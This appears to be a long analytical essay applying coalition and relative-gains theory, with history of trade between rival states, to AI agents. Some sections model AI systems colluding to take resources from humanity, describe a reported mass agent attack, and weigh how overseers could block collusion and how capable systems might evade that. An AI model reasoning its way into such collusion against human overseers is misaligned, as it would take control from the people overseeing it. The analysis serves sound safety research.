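A simple extension of the working formula gives a sense of how much pooling this takes. It's an illustration and doesn't come from the literature on states or on AI. Suppose equal agents form two blocs, and every agent passes a fraction $p$ of its gains to its own bloc. A makes a deal with B, a member of the other bloc. B keeps a fraction $1-p$ of what it gains, which A treats as the gain of one rival out of $N$. The rest goes to B's bloc. Since the only rival of B's bloc is A's bloc, A minds this part as much as it would mind the gain of a single rival. A's weight on B's gain is then

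$$r \times \left(\frac{1-p}{N} + p\right)$$

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for attacks that B could use against every agent at once. With 101 agents ($N = 100$) and $r = 1$, it gives:

| Fraction of gains pooled | Weight on B's gain | Number of equal rivals that would give the same weight | A's possible share of 25 units | A's payoff if A gets 10 and B gets 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
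| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 to 24.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 17 | 1.4 to 23.6 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 4.3 to 20.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 8.4 to 16.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 11.8 to 13.2 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | −5 |

Pooling 1% of gains doubles the weight A puts on B's gain, as halving the number of A's rivals would. At 20%, A is about as wary as an agent with five rivals. Adding more agents then barely reduces A's wariness, since the weight would still be 0.20 with 1,001 agents.

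So modest pooling undoes most of the dilution, but it doesn't stop most simple deals. A accepts the 10-against-15 deal until the blocs pool about 66% of their gains. Less pooling is enough to stop deals that either side can break. In the stag hunt about a joint computing project, if the blocs don't pool their gains, A should cooperate when it thinks B is more than 68% likely to cooperate. If they pool 20%, that threshold rises to 93%, and if they pool more than about 24%, A should defect whatever B does.

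If A's partner is in A's own bloc, the pooled part of the partner's gain strengthens A's side, so only the part the partner keeps counts against the deal. At $r = 1$ and $p = 0.2$, the weight on the partner's gain is 0.008, and at full pooling it is zero. A may even welcome the partner's gain if the bloc uses its pool to protect A.

Even without that benefit, A's payoff from the deal that gives it 10 and its partner 15 is 9.9 if the partner is an ally and 6.9 if the partner is in the other bloc. If the partner gains 15 either way, A would rather gain slightly more than 7 units by dealing with an ally than 10 by dealing with a member of the other bloc. Blocs therefore redirect trade towards allies as well as reducing it overall, and records of trade and alliances before 1914 can help test this.

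The formula assumes that A treats a threat to its bloc as a threat to itself. If A's bloc instead has fifty members and A expects to bear only a fiftieth of any harm, the weight it puts on B's gain at $p = 0.2$ is just 0.012, and A deals with B almost as freely as if there were no blocs. If all A's allies do the same, the other bloc may become dangerous without any single deal seeming important, which is how the AI outgrew the twenty human groups. A bloc that foresaw this might restrict its members' outside deals, much as governments restrict exports of military technology. The two-actor logic therefore applies in full again only if members are loyal to their bloc or controlled by it.

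With three equal blocs instead of two, A faces two rival blocs, and the weight on a pooled gain falls by half. At full pooling, 101 agents in three blocs are in the same position as three agents, and A accepts the 10-against-15 deal even at $r = 1$. If the blocs are unequal, a gain by a stronger bloc should count for more, as it did with capability weights.

### Why coalitions form, and how large they get

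Agents need a reason to form two blocs rather than five or none. The political scientist William Riker gave a well-known argument for a nearly even split. He claimed that only coalitions just large enough to win will form (reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*). The claim applies to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always a loss to others, between rational players who have perfect information and can pay each other for support.

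Suppose any majority of 101 agents can seize 100 units and share them equally. Each member of a 51-agent coalition gets 1.96 units, but would get only 0.99 if all 101 joined. The 51 therefore have no reason to admit anyone else, and the population splits into 51 winners and 50 losers.

This argument is relevant to agents that care only about relative gains ($r = 1$), because their payoffs always add up to zero, even if a deal creates something new. In the earlier example with four agents, the two that made a deal got 8.3 each, and the two that refused got −8.3 each. A deal between two such agents is in effect a small coalition against the bystanders. When $r$ is below 1, agents also value what cooperation creates, so a bloc may keep growing as long as each new member adds more than it takes.

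Critics have also questioned Riker's proof. *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions* presents counter-examples and concludes that the principle is unsound in general. According to the note, the number of players who can come out ahead does have an upper limit, but that doesn't mean the winning coalition will be as small as possible. For example, it might include extra members that join only to lose less.

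Riker argues that in real situations, people build coalitions as large as they *believe* will ensure winning. If members are unreliable, that coalition can be much larger than a bare majority. If each agent has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, all 51 members of a bare majority will do so only 0.5% of the time. To be at least 95% sure of 51 votes, the coalition needs 61 members.

Smaller blocs can also be worth forming if the losers don't lose everything. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, measures a voter's power as the chance that its vote decides the outcome when everyone votes at random. With nine independent voters, this chance is 27%. If three of them agree to all vote for whatever most of the three prefer, each member's chance rises to 39% and each outsider's falls to 16%. The other six can respond by forming two blocs of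 their own, but then everyone's chance is 25%, lower than at the start.

In Gelman's model, the best size for a single bloc is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 14 out of 101, far fewer than Riker's 51. The blocs also don't last, because outsiders have a reason to form new blocs or attract members from existing ones. If the three blocs of three merge, the voters are back where they began. Gelman suggests this may explain why politics can be unstable even when nobody's preferences change.

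These arguments don't imply that a large population will usually form two blocs. Two blocs seem most likely to form when the winners can take everything, for example by gaining control of all the computing power. AI agents that only vote on the rules of a shared marketplace might form many small blocs that keep changing.

### Partners that fear each other

A winning coalition can become dangerous to its own members. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) criticizes Riker's argument for assuming that someone can enforce coalition agreements, and instead models states as players in a game where no one can. In this model, systems of two to five states can be stable even if one state's gain is always another's loss, and three is in one precise sense the most stable number.

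If three agents have 40 units each and A and B attack C, A may take C's resources faster than B does. Once A has more than 60 of the 120 units, it is stronger than the other two combined, and B may be its next victim. B therefore has reason to switch sides and defend C before A gets that far. Wagner concludes that states often survive because their attackers can't stop each other from taking advantage of how the victim is divided up.

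C might also save itself by giving up some of its resources. If it hands A 20 units, A has exactly half the total. B and C are then just strong enough to resist A together, so each needs the other. Wagner credits Powell and Emerson Niou with this idea, but notes that it works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond. This condition may matter more for AI agents than for states, since an agent could transfer money or access to computers before its rivals could make a counter-offer.

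Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, likewise assume that leaders want more resources but temper this desire with the goal of survival. In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish between system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, and resource stability, in which wealth and power change only because some economies outperform others. C's transfer is compatible with system stability but not with resource stability. A balance of power may therefore help weak agents survive without protecting their resources.

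Balancing can also create two sides, at least for a while. If one agent approaches half the total strength, all the others have reason to unite against it. Each may then react to the leader's gains almost as if the leader were its only rival, while staying wary of allies that could become the next leader.

Fear of being expelled later can hold a large coalition together. *A Model of Balance of Power When N>2* (Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin, 2010) defines a coalition as self-enforcing when none of the smaller groups that could take it over would itself be self-enforcing. Suppose there are four equal agents, and any group with more than half the strength can expel the rest. Three of them could expel the fourth, but then two of those three could expel the other. Those two would be safe from each other, because neither has more than half of their combined strength. Since any of the three could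 be the next one expelled, they have reason to leave the fourth alone.

By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 equal agents are self-enforcing, so a population of 101 would shrink to 64. But small changes in strength can make such a group unstable. If one agent in a group of four falls from 1 unit of strength to 0.9, any two of the others have 2 of the 3.9 units, which is enough to expel the remaining two.

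Binding agreements also remove this restraint. If three of the four equal agents can promise not to turn on each other, they no longer have a reason to spare the fourth. Khovanskaya and colleagues find that even temporary binding agreements make a minimal coalition possible and destabilise a large one. Wagner similarly finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce the stability of international systems. This seriously complicates the hope that AI agents will keep the peace by making promises that software can enforce. The agents might use those promises to form a smaller coalition and abandon a larger arrangement that includes humans.

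### What breaks a bloc

Without binding agreements, the smallest winning coalition is also easy to break. In the example with 101 agents, the 50 outsiders can offer one of the 51 winners 10 units to switch sides. That is more than its current share of 1.96, and the outsiders can split the remaining 90 units, getting 1.8 each instead of nothing. The original coalition could match the offer by giving that member 10 units and the others 1.8 each, but then the outsiders could make the same offer to another member.

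Disputes over division like this one should affect AI agents differently depending on what they want. If two copies of a model both want to cure a disease, they have nothing to divide, and either can hand its resources to the other. But if each wants to control the same data centre itself, their goals conflict even though they sound identical. Whether copies form a natural bloc therefore depends on whether they value the same outcome or each want something for themselves.

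Side offers may also work less well on some AI agents. For example, human overseers could promise extra resources to the first agent that reports a plot. But an instance (a running copy of a model) that its operator will delete tonight has no use for the reward unless it cares about something that will outlast it, such as the project it is working on.

AI agents might be able to make commitments about digital resources more easily than states can. Two agents could place money in a program that releases it only after both have delivered what they promised. Promises about future behaviour are harder to enforce, because a developer can retrain an agent and the new version may not keep them. An agreement to share control of a power station would also need someone to enforce it outside the software.

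Goldstein describes how AI systems might build a bloc gradually. They could start with small joint actions, such as strikes against companies that use AI workers, and then fund research that benefits them all. Later they could make decisions by online polling, pool resources through digital currencies, and pay for forces that protect them from humans and rogue AIs. Eventually those forces could back a system of taxes. In the pooling formula, $p$ is the rate of a tax that pays for a common defence. A 20% tax would be enough to give a hundred rivals the same effect as five, provided that the taxing system is one of two rival blocs.

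### Copies and shared developers

AI agents might also start out in blocs, because many of them are copies of the same model. For example, three AI models might have a thousand instances each. If all 3,000 instances act independently, each has 2,999 rivals and, at $r = 1$, puts a weight of 0.0003 on any one rival's gain. If the copies of each model pool everything, there are only three actors, and the weight on a rival model's gain is 0.5. If two of the models then ally, the third faces one opponent and the weight rises to 1, even though there are still 3,000 instances.

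In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many instances can therefore act together even if some don't take part. Laboratory experiments can help show what makes such coordination more or less likely.

Copies won't always be on the same side. If a thousand companies each rent an instance that works only for its renter, the companies are the actors, and two copies may compete as hard as any other two agents. But if the developer can instruct or update all the instances at once, it can turn them into a bloc regardless of what the companies want. A company worried about a rival's AI agent should ask who else controls it, as well as what it has been told to do.

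Models from different developers may also have something in common if humans can switch them all off. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, could take 100 units from humanity and then compete for all of it with equal chances of winning. Each would gain 50 units on average. If they regard only each other as rivals, A's payoff from colluding is $50 - 50r$, which falls to zero at $r = 1$, so the rivalry between them protects humanity.

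If A and B also regard humanity as a rival, humanity's loss of 100 units brings the average gain of A's two rivals to −25, and A's payoff is $50 + 25r$. The more A cares about relative gains, the more it wants to collude with B. Adding a third party helps A and B cooperate here, as dilution would suggest, but they cooperate at the third party's expense.

AIs needn't line up against humans, however. An AI that expects to lose the later contest with B might do better to side with humanity. Humans could also ally with different AIs against each other, as when two states in conflict each rely on their own AI systems. In either case, the world may split into two blocs, at least one of which includes both humans and AIs.

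### Can humans keep AI agents from colluding?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that humans could safely use very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the argument with later comments. In Drexler's view, AI systems can collude more easily if they are few, similar, and able to communicate freely. Collusion is also easier if they interact repeatedly, can observe each other's actions, and know that the others are in the same situation, and if the plan still works when some of them refuse to join.

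Developers can often create the opposite conditions, and Drexler thinks they will often have ordinary practical reasons to do so. They might use several different systems to propose a plan, others to check it for mistakes, and specialised systems to carry it out, while humans make the main decisions. The checking systems can have goals that conflict with those of the proposing systems. Developers can also limit what the systems tell each other, and give the same fixed model a series of separate problems so that it has no shared history with the others.

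How much safety this provides depends heavily on how many systems must join the plot. In the table below, each system is 80% likely to collude:

| Number of systems | Chance of success if all must join | Chance if 60% are enough | Chance if all decide alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 33% | 94% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 97% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 80% |

The first two columns of probabilities assume that the systems decide independently. If twenty systems check a plan and one honest warning can stop it, collusion will probably fail. If twelve of the twenty are enough to carry out an attack, the attack will almost certainly succeed. Adding systems therefore makes a review safer but can make an attack more likely. If all the systems are copies that decide alike, adding more makes no difference.

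An important objection is that very capable systems might find ways to cooperate that their designers didn't foresee. If twenty systems would all do better by colluding than by exposing each other, each has a reason to look for a way to do it. They might not need to communicate if each can predict what the others will do. Two systems with conflicting long-term goals might still collude, because each may prefer an even chance of getting the future it wants over letting humans shut them both down.

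Drexler claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. Overseers could also rerun a saved copy of a system many times with fake partners, so that it could never distinguish real offers to collude from fake ones. This may not work for long against a system that is much better at spotting fakes than humans are at making them.

It is also unclear whether developers would maintain these conditions. Language models learn from much of the same text, and companies want agents that can use the internet, remember earlier work and deal with other agents. Drexler's argument therefore seems stronger for systems that answer separate questions than for a large population of agents that own resources and trade with each other.

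Some of the conditions that prevent collusion among trading agents would also prevent useful deals, because agents that meet only once or know nothing about each other have little reason to trust a partner. A public record of kept promises would make trade easier, but it would also help agents find reliable partners to collude with.

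## Trade between rival states under two and several great powers

Researchers can use trade records to test Snidal's prediction that relative gains matter less as the number of rivals grows. If he is right, a state should trade more freely with a dangerous rival in a multipolar system, where three or more great powers have comparable strength, than in a bipolar one, where two dominate.

*Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) examines two pairs of states from multipolar periods, Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second. The states in each pair had good reason to fear each other, but the paper concludes that relative economic gains were not very important in either case.

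### Britain and Germany before 1914

In 1910, Britain imported £58 million of German goods, excluding those it re-exported. These made up a tenth of all its imports and included sugar, steel and chemical dyes. Britain exported £37 million of its own products to Germany, including coal, yarn and cloth.

British officials knew that this trade might strengthen an enemy. Predictions that Germany's economy would overtake Britain's were common in British politics for two decades before the war, and the two countries were competing to build battleships. In 1911 the government set up a subcommittee on trading with the enemy, to decide how much trade to allow if war broke out. But Britain kept its markets open in peacetime, although Germany taxed imports. Britain responded to the danger by building more ships and settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907.

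A rough calculation shows why this could have been sensible. Suppose the trade brought Britain a benefit worth 10% of its value and Germany 20%. These percentages are invented and heavily favour Germany. On £95 million of trade, Germany would gain £9.5 million a year more than Britain. Germany spent about 4% of its national income on its armed forces at the time, and the same share of the difference would be £380,000 a year. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that set the pattern for the naval race, cost about £1.8 million, so Germany would have needed nearly five years of this extra spending to buy one such ship.

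But if Germany had spent the whole difference on its navy, it could have bought five ships a year. As in Powell's model, the danger depends on how much of its gain a rival turns into military force.

### The United States and Japan before 1941

Japan sold the United States mainly raw silk and bought oil, scrap iron, cotton and machinery. These purchases had obvious military value after Japan invaded China in 1937, since most of Japan's oil came from America.

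The American government responded slowly. In 1938 it asked manufacturers not to sell aircraft to Japan, and in 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. It restricted aviation fuel and scrap iron in 1940. In July 1941 it froze Japanese assets, which in practice stopped the sale of oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. President Roosevelt had worried that an oil embargo would push Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, which it went on to do.

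For three years after the invasion of China, the United States kept selling Japan much of what its forces needed. When it did cut trade, it was trying to stop Japan's conquests, and a more equal split of the profits from silk and oil would not have satisfied it. This partly supports Liberman's reading. However, a realist could reply that a state concerned with relative gains should refuse to sell a rival oil that will fuel its warships. The American case therefore seems weaker evidence for Liberman than the British one.

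### Why refusing trade may buy little security

Liberman gives three reasons why gaps in economic gains are less dangerous when there are several great powers, or matter less than realists think. When alliances are fluid, a state is unlikely to become safer by trading less. The countries that threaten each other most tend to have only small gaps in their gains from trade. And economic conflict can make a potential enemy more hostile, as Roosevelt feared.

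The argument about alliances is the one that depends on the number of powers. Suppose A and B have 100 units of strength each, and a deal would give A 10 and B 15. If they are the only two powers, the deal puts B ahead by 115 to 110. Now add C, which has 40 units and might join either side:

| | No deal | Deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C joins A | A's side leads 140 to 100 | A's side leads 150 to 115 |
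| C joins B | B's side leads 140 to 100 | B's side leads 155 to 110 |

C's choice now decides which side is stronger, whether or not A and B trade. A would do better to try to win C over, and the 10 units from the deal might help with that. Britain did roughly this when it traded with Germany and aligned itself with France and Russia.

In this argument, A may fear B as much as ever and still find that refusing the deal is a poor way to protect itself, whereas the averaging formula assumes that A minds B's gain less because B has other rivals. The argument fails if the two sides are already fixed and nearly equal, because a small gain could then decide which side is stronger.

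### Gowa's argument about allies

Joanne Gowa's *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989) reached a conclusion that looks like the opposite of Liberman's. Other scholars had explained the scarcity of open markets as a prisoner's dilemma over whether to tax imports. Gowa thought this left out what she called security externalities. Trade makes both partners richer, and either can spend the new wealth on its armed forces, which helps the other if they are allies and harms it if they are enemies.

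She concluded that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them, and that alliances are more likely to become free-trade areas in a bipolar system than in a multipolar one. With only two great powers, an ally's only alternative is the enemy, so its gains from trade will probably stay within the alliance. With several, an ally may later join a different coalition and take its gains with it.

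A small calculation, which is not Gowa's, shows how this fits with Liberman's argument. Take the familiar deal that gives A 10 and B 15. Suppose B's 15 units count fully in A's favour if B takes A's side in a later conflict, and fully against A if it doesn't. If $s$ is the chance that B takes A's side, A's payoff is

$$10 + 15s - 15(1-s) = 30s - 5$$

Suppose each state has a 95% chance of staying on its present side in a bipolar system, but only a 60% chance in a multipolar one:

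| B's relationship with A today | A's payoff in a bipolar system | A's payoff in a multipolar system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 23.5 | 13 |
| Rival | −3.5 | 7 |

Fluid alliances make an ally's gain less valuable and a rival's gain less dangerous. Gowa was writing mainly about the first row and Liberman about the second, so both can be right. A would refuse the rival's deal in the bipolar system and accept it in the multipolar one, as Snidal would predict. Whether multipolarity increases trade overall depends on how a state's trade would be divided between allies and rivals.

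### The statistical evidence

Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested her argument in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). They used trade data for pairs of major powers over an 80-year period beginning in 1905, which covers a multipolar era before the Second World War and a bipolar one after it. They started with the standard gravity model, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. They then estimated how much more allies traded than the model would otherwise predict.

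Alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and the effect was stronger under bipolarity. This supports Gowa's argument but isn't evidence against Liberman's. In the table above, A values the deal with an ally 27 units more than the deal with a rival under bipolarity, but only 6 units more under multipolarity. Both arguments therefore imply that alliances affect trade most under bipolarity. A stronger alliance effect could come from more trade with allies, less trade with rivals, or both.

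Cold War policy suggests that at least some of it came from less trade with rivals. From about 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated a list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. They did this in peacetime, whereas Britain's subcommittee in 1911 was planning restrictions only for a war. The controls didn't cover all goods, and the United States sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain in the 1970s, presumably because grain has little direct military use.

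It's difficult to know how much of the difference is due to polarity. The Soviet Union had a planned economy and might have traded little with the West even without a military rivalry. The Western allies were rebuilding their economies together under trade rules that the United States had promoted. Comparing the years before and after 1945 mixes the effects of polarity with these other influences.

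### Did trade follow the alliances before 1914?

Europe before the First World War was multipolar, but its powers were forming two groups. Germany had alliances with Austria-Hungary and Italy. France had one with Russia, and Britain moved closer to both without promising to fight for either. If these groups were already acting as blocs, trade should have shifted towards allies, as it does in the pooling formula for AI agents.

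Figures that Edgar Crammond published in 1914, reproduced in Econbrowser's *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (2024), give little sign of this. They show the share of German trade with the British Empire, Russia, France and Italy, all of which Germany later fought:

| | 1900 | 1911 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of German imports from the four | 42.1% | 43.7% |
| Share of German exports to the four | 48.1% | 38.0% |

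Germany became slightly more dependent on future enemies for its imports. The share of its exports that went to them fell by ten percentage points, but Econbrowser points out that the difference went mostly to the rest of the world, not to allies such as Austria-Hungary. Crammond attributed this to Germany's lack of an overseas empire that could trade with it on a large scale, which meant it had to look for customers everywhere. Germany's total exports also grew by well over half, so it sold more to the four future enemies in 1911 than in 1900 despite their smaller share.

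Italy complicates the comparison because it was still Germany's ally in 1911. It stayed neutral when war broke out and joined the other side in 1915, so it is a better example of a fluid alliance than of a future enemy. A German official who had welcomed Italy's gains from trade in 1911 because Italy was an ally would have been proved wrong within four years.

### American policy towards Japanese industry

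Some of the clearest expressions of concern about relative gains came from the United States in its dealings with an ally, Japan. *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, examines how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

The aircraft dispute concerned the FSX, a fighter the two countries had agreed to develop together from the American F-16. Critics in Washington feared that Japan would use what it learned to build a civil aircraft industry. In 1989 the American government reopened the agreement, secured about 40% of the production work for American firms and limited Japan's access to sensitive software. In the satellite dispute, the American government threatened Japan with trade sanctions for reserving government satellite purchases for Japanese makers, and Japan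 agreed in 1990 to open some of those purchases to foreign firms.

The outcome was different for high-definition television. Supporters of an American programme said that it would affect many other industries. Rhonda Crane warned that the wrong choice of system could damage the economy and national security, while the right one would open new markets and secure a technology base. Many officials shared the worry about Japan, but the government declined to fund a large programme, partly because it was reluctant to favour particular industries. Mastanduno's cases therefore show that strong relative-gains concerns do not always determine policy.

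Liberman objects that studies of this kind don't separate policies meant to increase security from policies meant to increase prosperity. Japan depended on American protection and was very unlikely to use its aircraft against the United States. American officials had an ordinary economic reason to worry, since a strong Japanese aircraft industry could take sales from Boeing. Suppose the FSX deal was worth 10 units to the United States at first but would cost it 12 in lost sales later. Its absolute gain would be −2, and it should refuse even if it didn't care about Japan's gain. Crane appeals to both motives in one sentence, which shows how easily they mix.

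This objection seems right about what Mastanduno's cases can prove, but it is less reassuring about AI agents. An agent with an instrumental concern may refuse a deal whether it expects to lose in a fight or in a market. The distinction matters more for finding a remedy, since a guarantee against attack would not help an agent that expects its partner to take its customers.

### How much the history can prove

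There have been few bipolar systems to compare with the many multipolar ones, as the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) notes. Besides the Cold War, it counts the rivalry between Britain and France in the 18th century as bipolar. High duties and bans held back trade between those two countries for most of that century, which fits the theory. But governments then often restricted trade with countries they didn't fear, so this case adds little support for it.

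Scholars also sometimes disagree about which kind of system existed at a given time. The Stimson Center cites three analyses that classify 1919 differently, as unipolar (with one dominant power), as multipolar with a fairly even balance, and as multipolar with a few clear leaders.

Britain's open markets before 1914 have other explanations. Voters liked cheap food, and in 1906 they heavily defeated a party that was divided over proposed tariffs. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that an open world economy needs a dominant power to lead it, and Britain arguably did so before 1914, as the United States did among its allies after 1945. On that view, a single leader kept markets open in both periods, and the number of great powers mattered less.

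Trade can also survive war. Barbieri and Levy (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, compared trade before, during and after wars for seven pairs of states since 1870. In most cases war had no significant effect on their trade, though it sometimes caused a temporary fall. If states often keep trading while they fight, Britain's peacetime trade with Germany is weaker evidence about the effects of multipolarity than Liberman suggests.

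Both of his pairs of states later went to war. That made them hard cases for his argument, because concern with relative gains should have been strongest between states that were about to fight, and it makes the weakness of that concern in Britain more striking. However, officials' decisions show only how they judged the danger, and they may have judged it badly, since American oil and scrap iron helped Japan build and run the forces that attacked the United States.

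The timing of the American restrictions gives some support to the argument about fluid alliances. The United States banned all scrap iron exports to Japan in September 1940, the same week Japan allied with Germany and Italy. The immediate cause was Japan's move into northern Indochina that month, so this evidence is limited, but trade did become harder as the sides became fixed.

### From states to AI agents

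The calculation about which side B will take applies to AI agents as well as to states, but the chance of switching sides could be much higher or much lower for agents. An independent agent might change partners in seconds, which would bring it closer to the multipolar column of the table. But if two developers controlled thousands of agents between them, the agents couldn't choose to switch, and they would be more rigidly divided than Europe ever was.

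Grinberg (2021), in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, argues that wartime trade depends on how quickly the enemy can benefit militarily. States ban more products when they expect a long war, because the enemy will have time to use what it gains, and they cut off more trade as the war comes closer to threatening their survival. A product that takes two years to become military strength is fairly safe to sell in a war that will last six months. An AI agent might put new computing power to use against a rival within hours, so almost no conflict would be short enough to make the sale safe. Fluid alliances are also less useful at that speed, because an agent might need help before it knew it was in danger. Britain, by contrast, could see German battleships under construction and had years to find allies.

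An AI agent that buys a better training method can also pass it on to all its allies, whereas Germany could burn a ton of British coal only once. Suppose A sells such a method to B for 10 units. A's own allies already have it, and it is worth 15 units to B and to each of B's nine allies. If B shares it, the other side gains 150 units instead of 15. Even if each of the ten has only a 60% chance of staying on that side, A's payoff is −20, compared with 7 if B couldn't share the method. States have the same problem with technology, as the FSX dispute shows, but much of the trade before both wars was in goods that their buyers used up.

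AI agents may also find it easier than states to hide what they gain. The British government knew the value of its trade with Germany from customs records, and American officials knew how much oil Japan was buying. An agent that sells a research result may not know whether it saved the buyer a day of work or a year. Large data centres are hard to conceal, so rivals might still see an agent's physical growth, but better algorithms leave few traces outside the computers that run them. The officials Liberman describes could see a rival's gains and decide to tolerate them, but an agent that can't see those gains may refuse deals that Britain would have accepted.

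## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can run language models through the same game many times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with historical rivalries between states. This lets them test the predictions that extra rivals make deals between two agents easier and make no difference to actions that affect every rival. Most experiments so far use two agents or a group of fixed size, so they mainly test whether rivals' gains make language models less likely to cooperate at all.

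### Two models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. In general, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if it gained a 5-point lead. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

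Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, Payne gave the models a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Leaving out the games between copies, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back even while it was losing ground, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it could exploit this reputation for restraint. In one game it mostly held back until turn 19 of 20, when it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. A random accident built into the simulation then turned the strikes into all-out war. Payne suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but notes that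 nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, and all six had deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, that would have happened only about 3% of the time. So the difference probably isn't luck, but the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the side with more territory on turn 15 would win all of a mineral deposit. In another, Payne told both models that whoever struck first would probably survive. He acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

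None of this shows a concern with relative gains, because territory in the game is a fixed total and whatever A gains, B loses. If A gains $g$, the working formula gives it a payoff of $g - r \times (-g) = (1+r)g$. This payoff rises with $g$ at any $r$, so changing $r$ never changes how A ranks its options. A model maximizing its own territory would therefore play the same way as one maximizing its lead over its opponent.

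For the same reason, it isn't very informative that no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". A concession meant giving up territory, and the rules offered little in return. GPT-5.2's restraint is more informative, because the model gave up territory to avoid using nuclear weapons and so apparently had a goal besides winning.

The games do offer some evidence on how readily AI systems would attack each other. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After one side took a nuclear-level action (which includes threats), the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. But some scenarios strongly encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", so these rates may reflect the instructions as much as the models.

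Playing against a copy didn't reliably make the models more peaceful. The two copies of Claude finished their game in 7 turns and the two copies of Gemini in 9, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so the results don't support a ranking of the models. But they show that copies can fight when someone gives them opposed goals, even though hundreds of OpenAI agents acted together in the July 2026 attack.

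### Would a model pay to hold a rival back?

To detect a relative-gains concern, an experiment needs a choice in which an agent must give up some of its own gain to increase its lead over a rival. For example, an agent could give up 2 units to make its only rival lose 5. In the working formula, this is worthwhile only if $r$ is above 0.4.

*neuralFOMO* (2025) tests for envy of this kind. When the researchers increased the differences between payoffs, Llama-4-Maverick switched to options that heavily penalised its opponent, even when this reduced its own payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the same option, and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B continued to favour fairness as it fell further behind. Across the models, scores for self-interest rose with the stakes, while scores for relative advantage generally fell. A single $r$ may therefore not describe language models, because $r$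 differs between models and can change with the size of the payoffs.

Some agents even behave as if $r$ were negative, meaning that they value what others gain. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent's choices with a formula that adds the other agents' weighted payoffs to its own and subtracts a penalty for acting differently from them. Among identical agents, the weight tended to drift towards 1, so that each in effect maximised the group's total payoff. This didn't happen among very different agents. The agents didn't know each other's payoffs and often mirrored one another, so the apparent goodwill may partly be imitation.

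### When helping costs nothing

A model might also hold a rival back by refusing to help it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where helping was free. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents usually held the missing pieces, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. A completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it and nothing for the agents that helped. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise total revenue.

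A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed about 204 tasks. The second column below shows the models' results as percentages of that number. To find out why the models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. In one version, a program sent all the requests, and the models mainly had to answer them. In the other, a program answered every request, and the models had to ask for what they needed.

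| Model | Ordinary game | Program sends requests | Program answers requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

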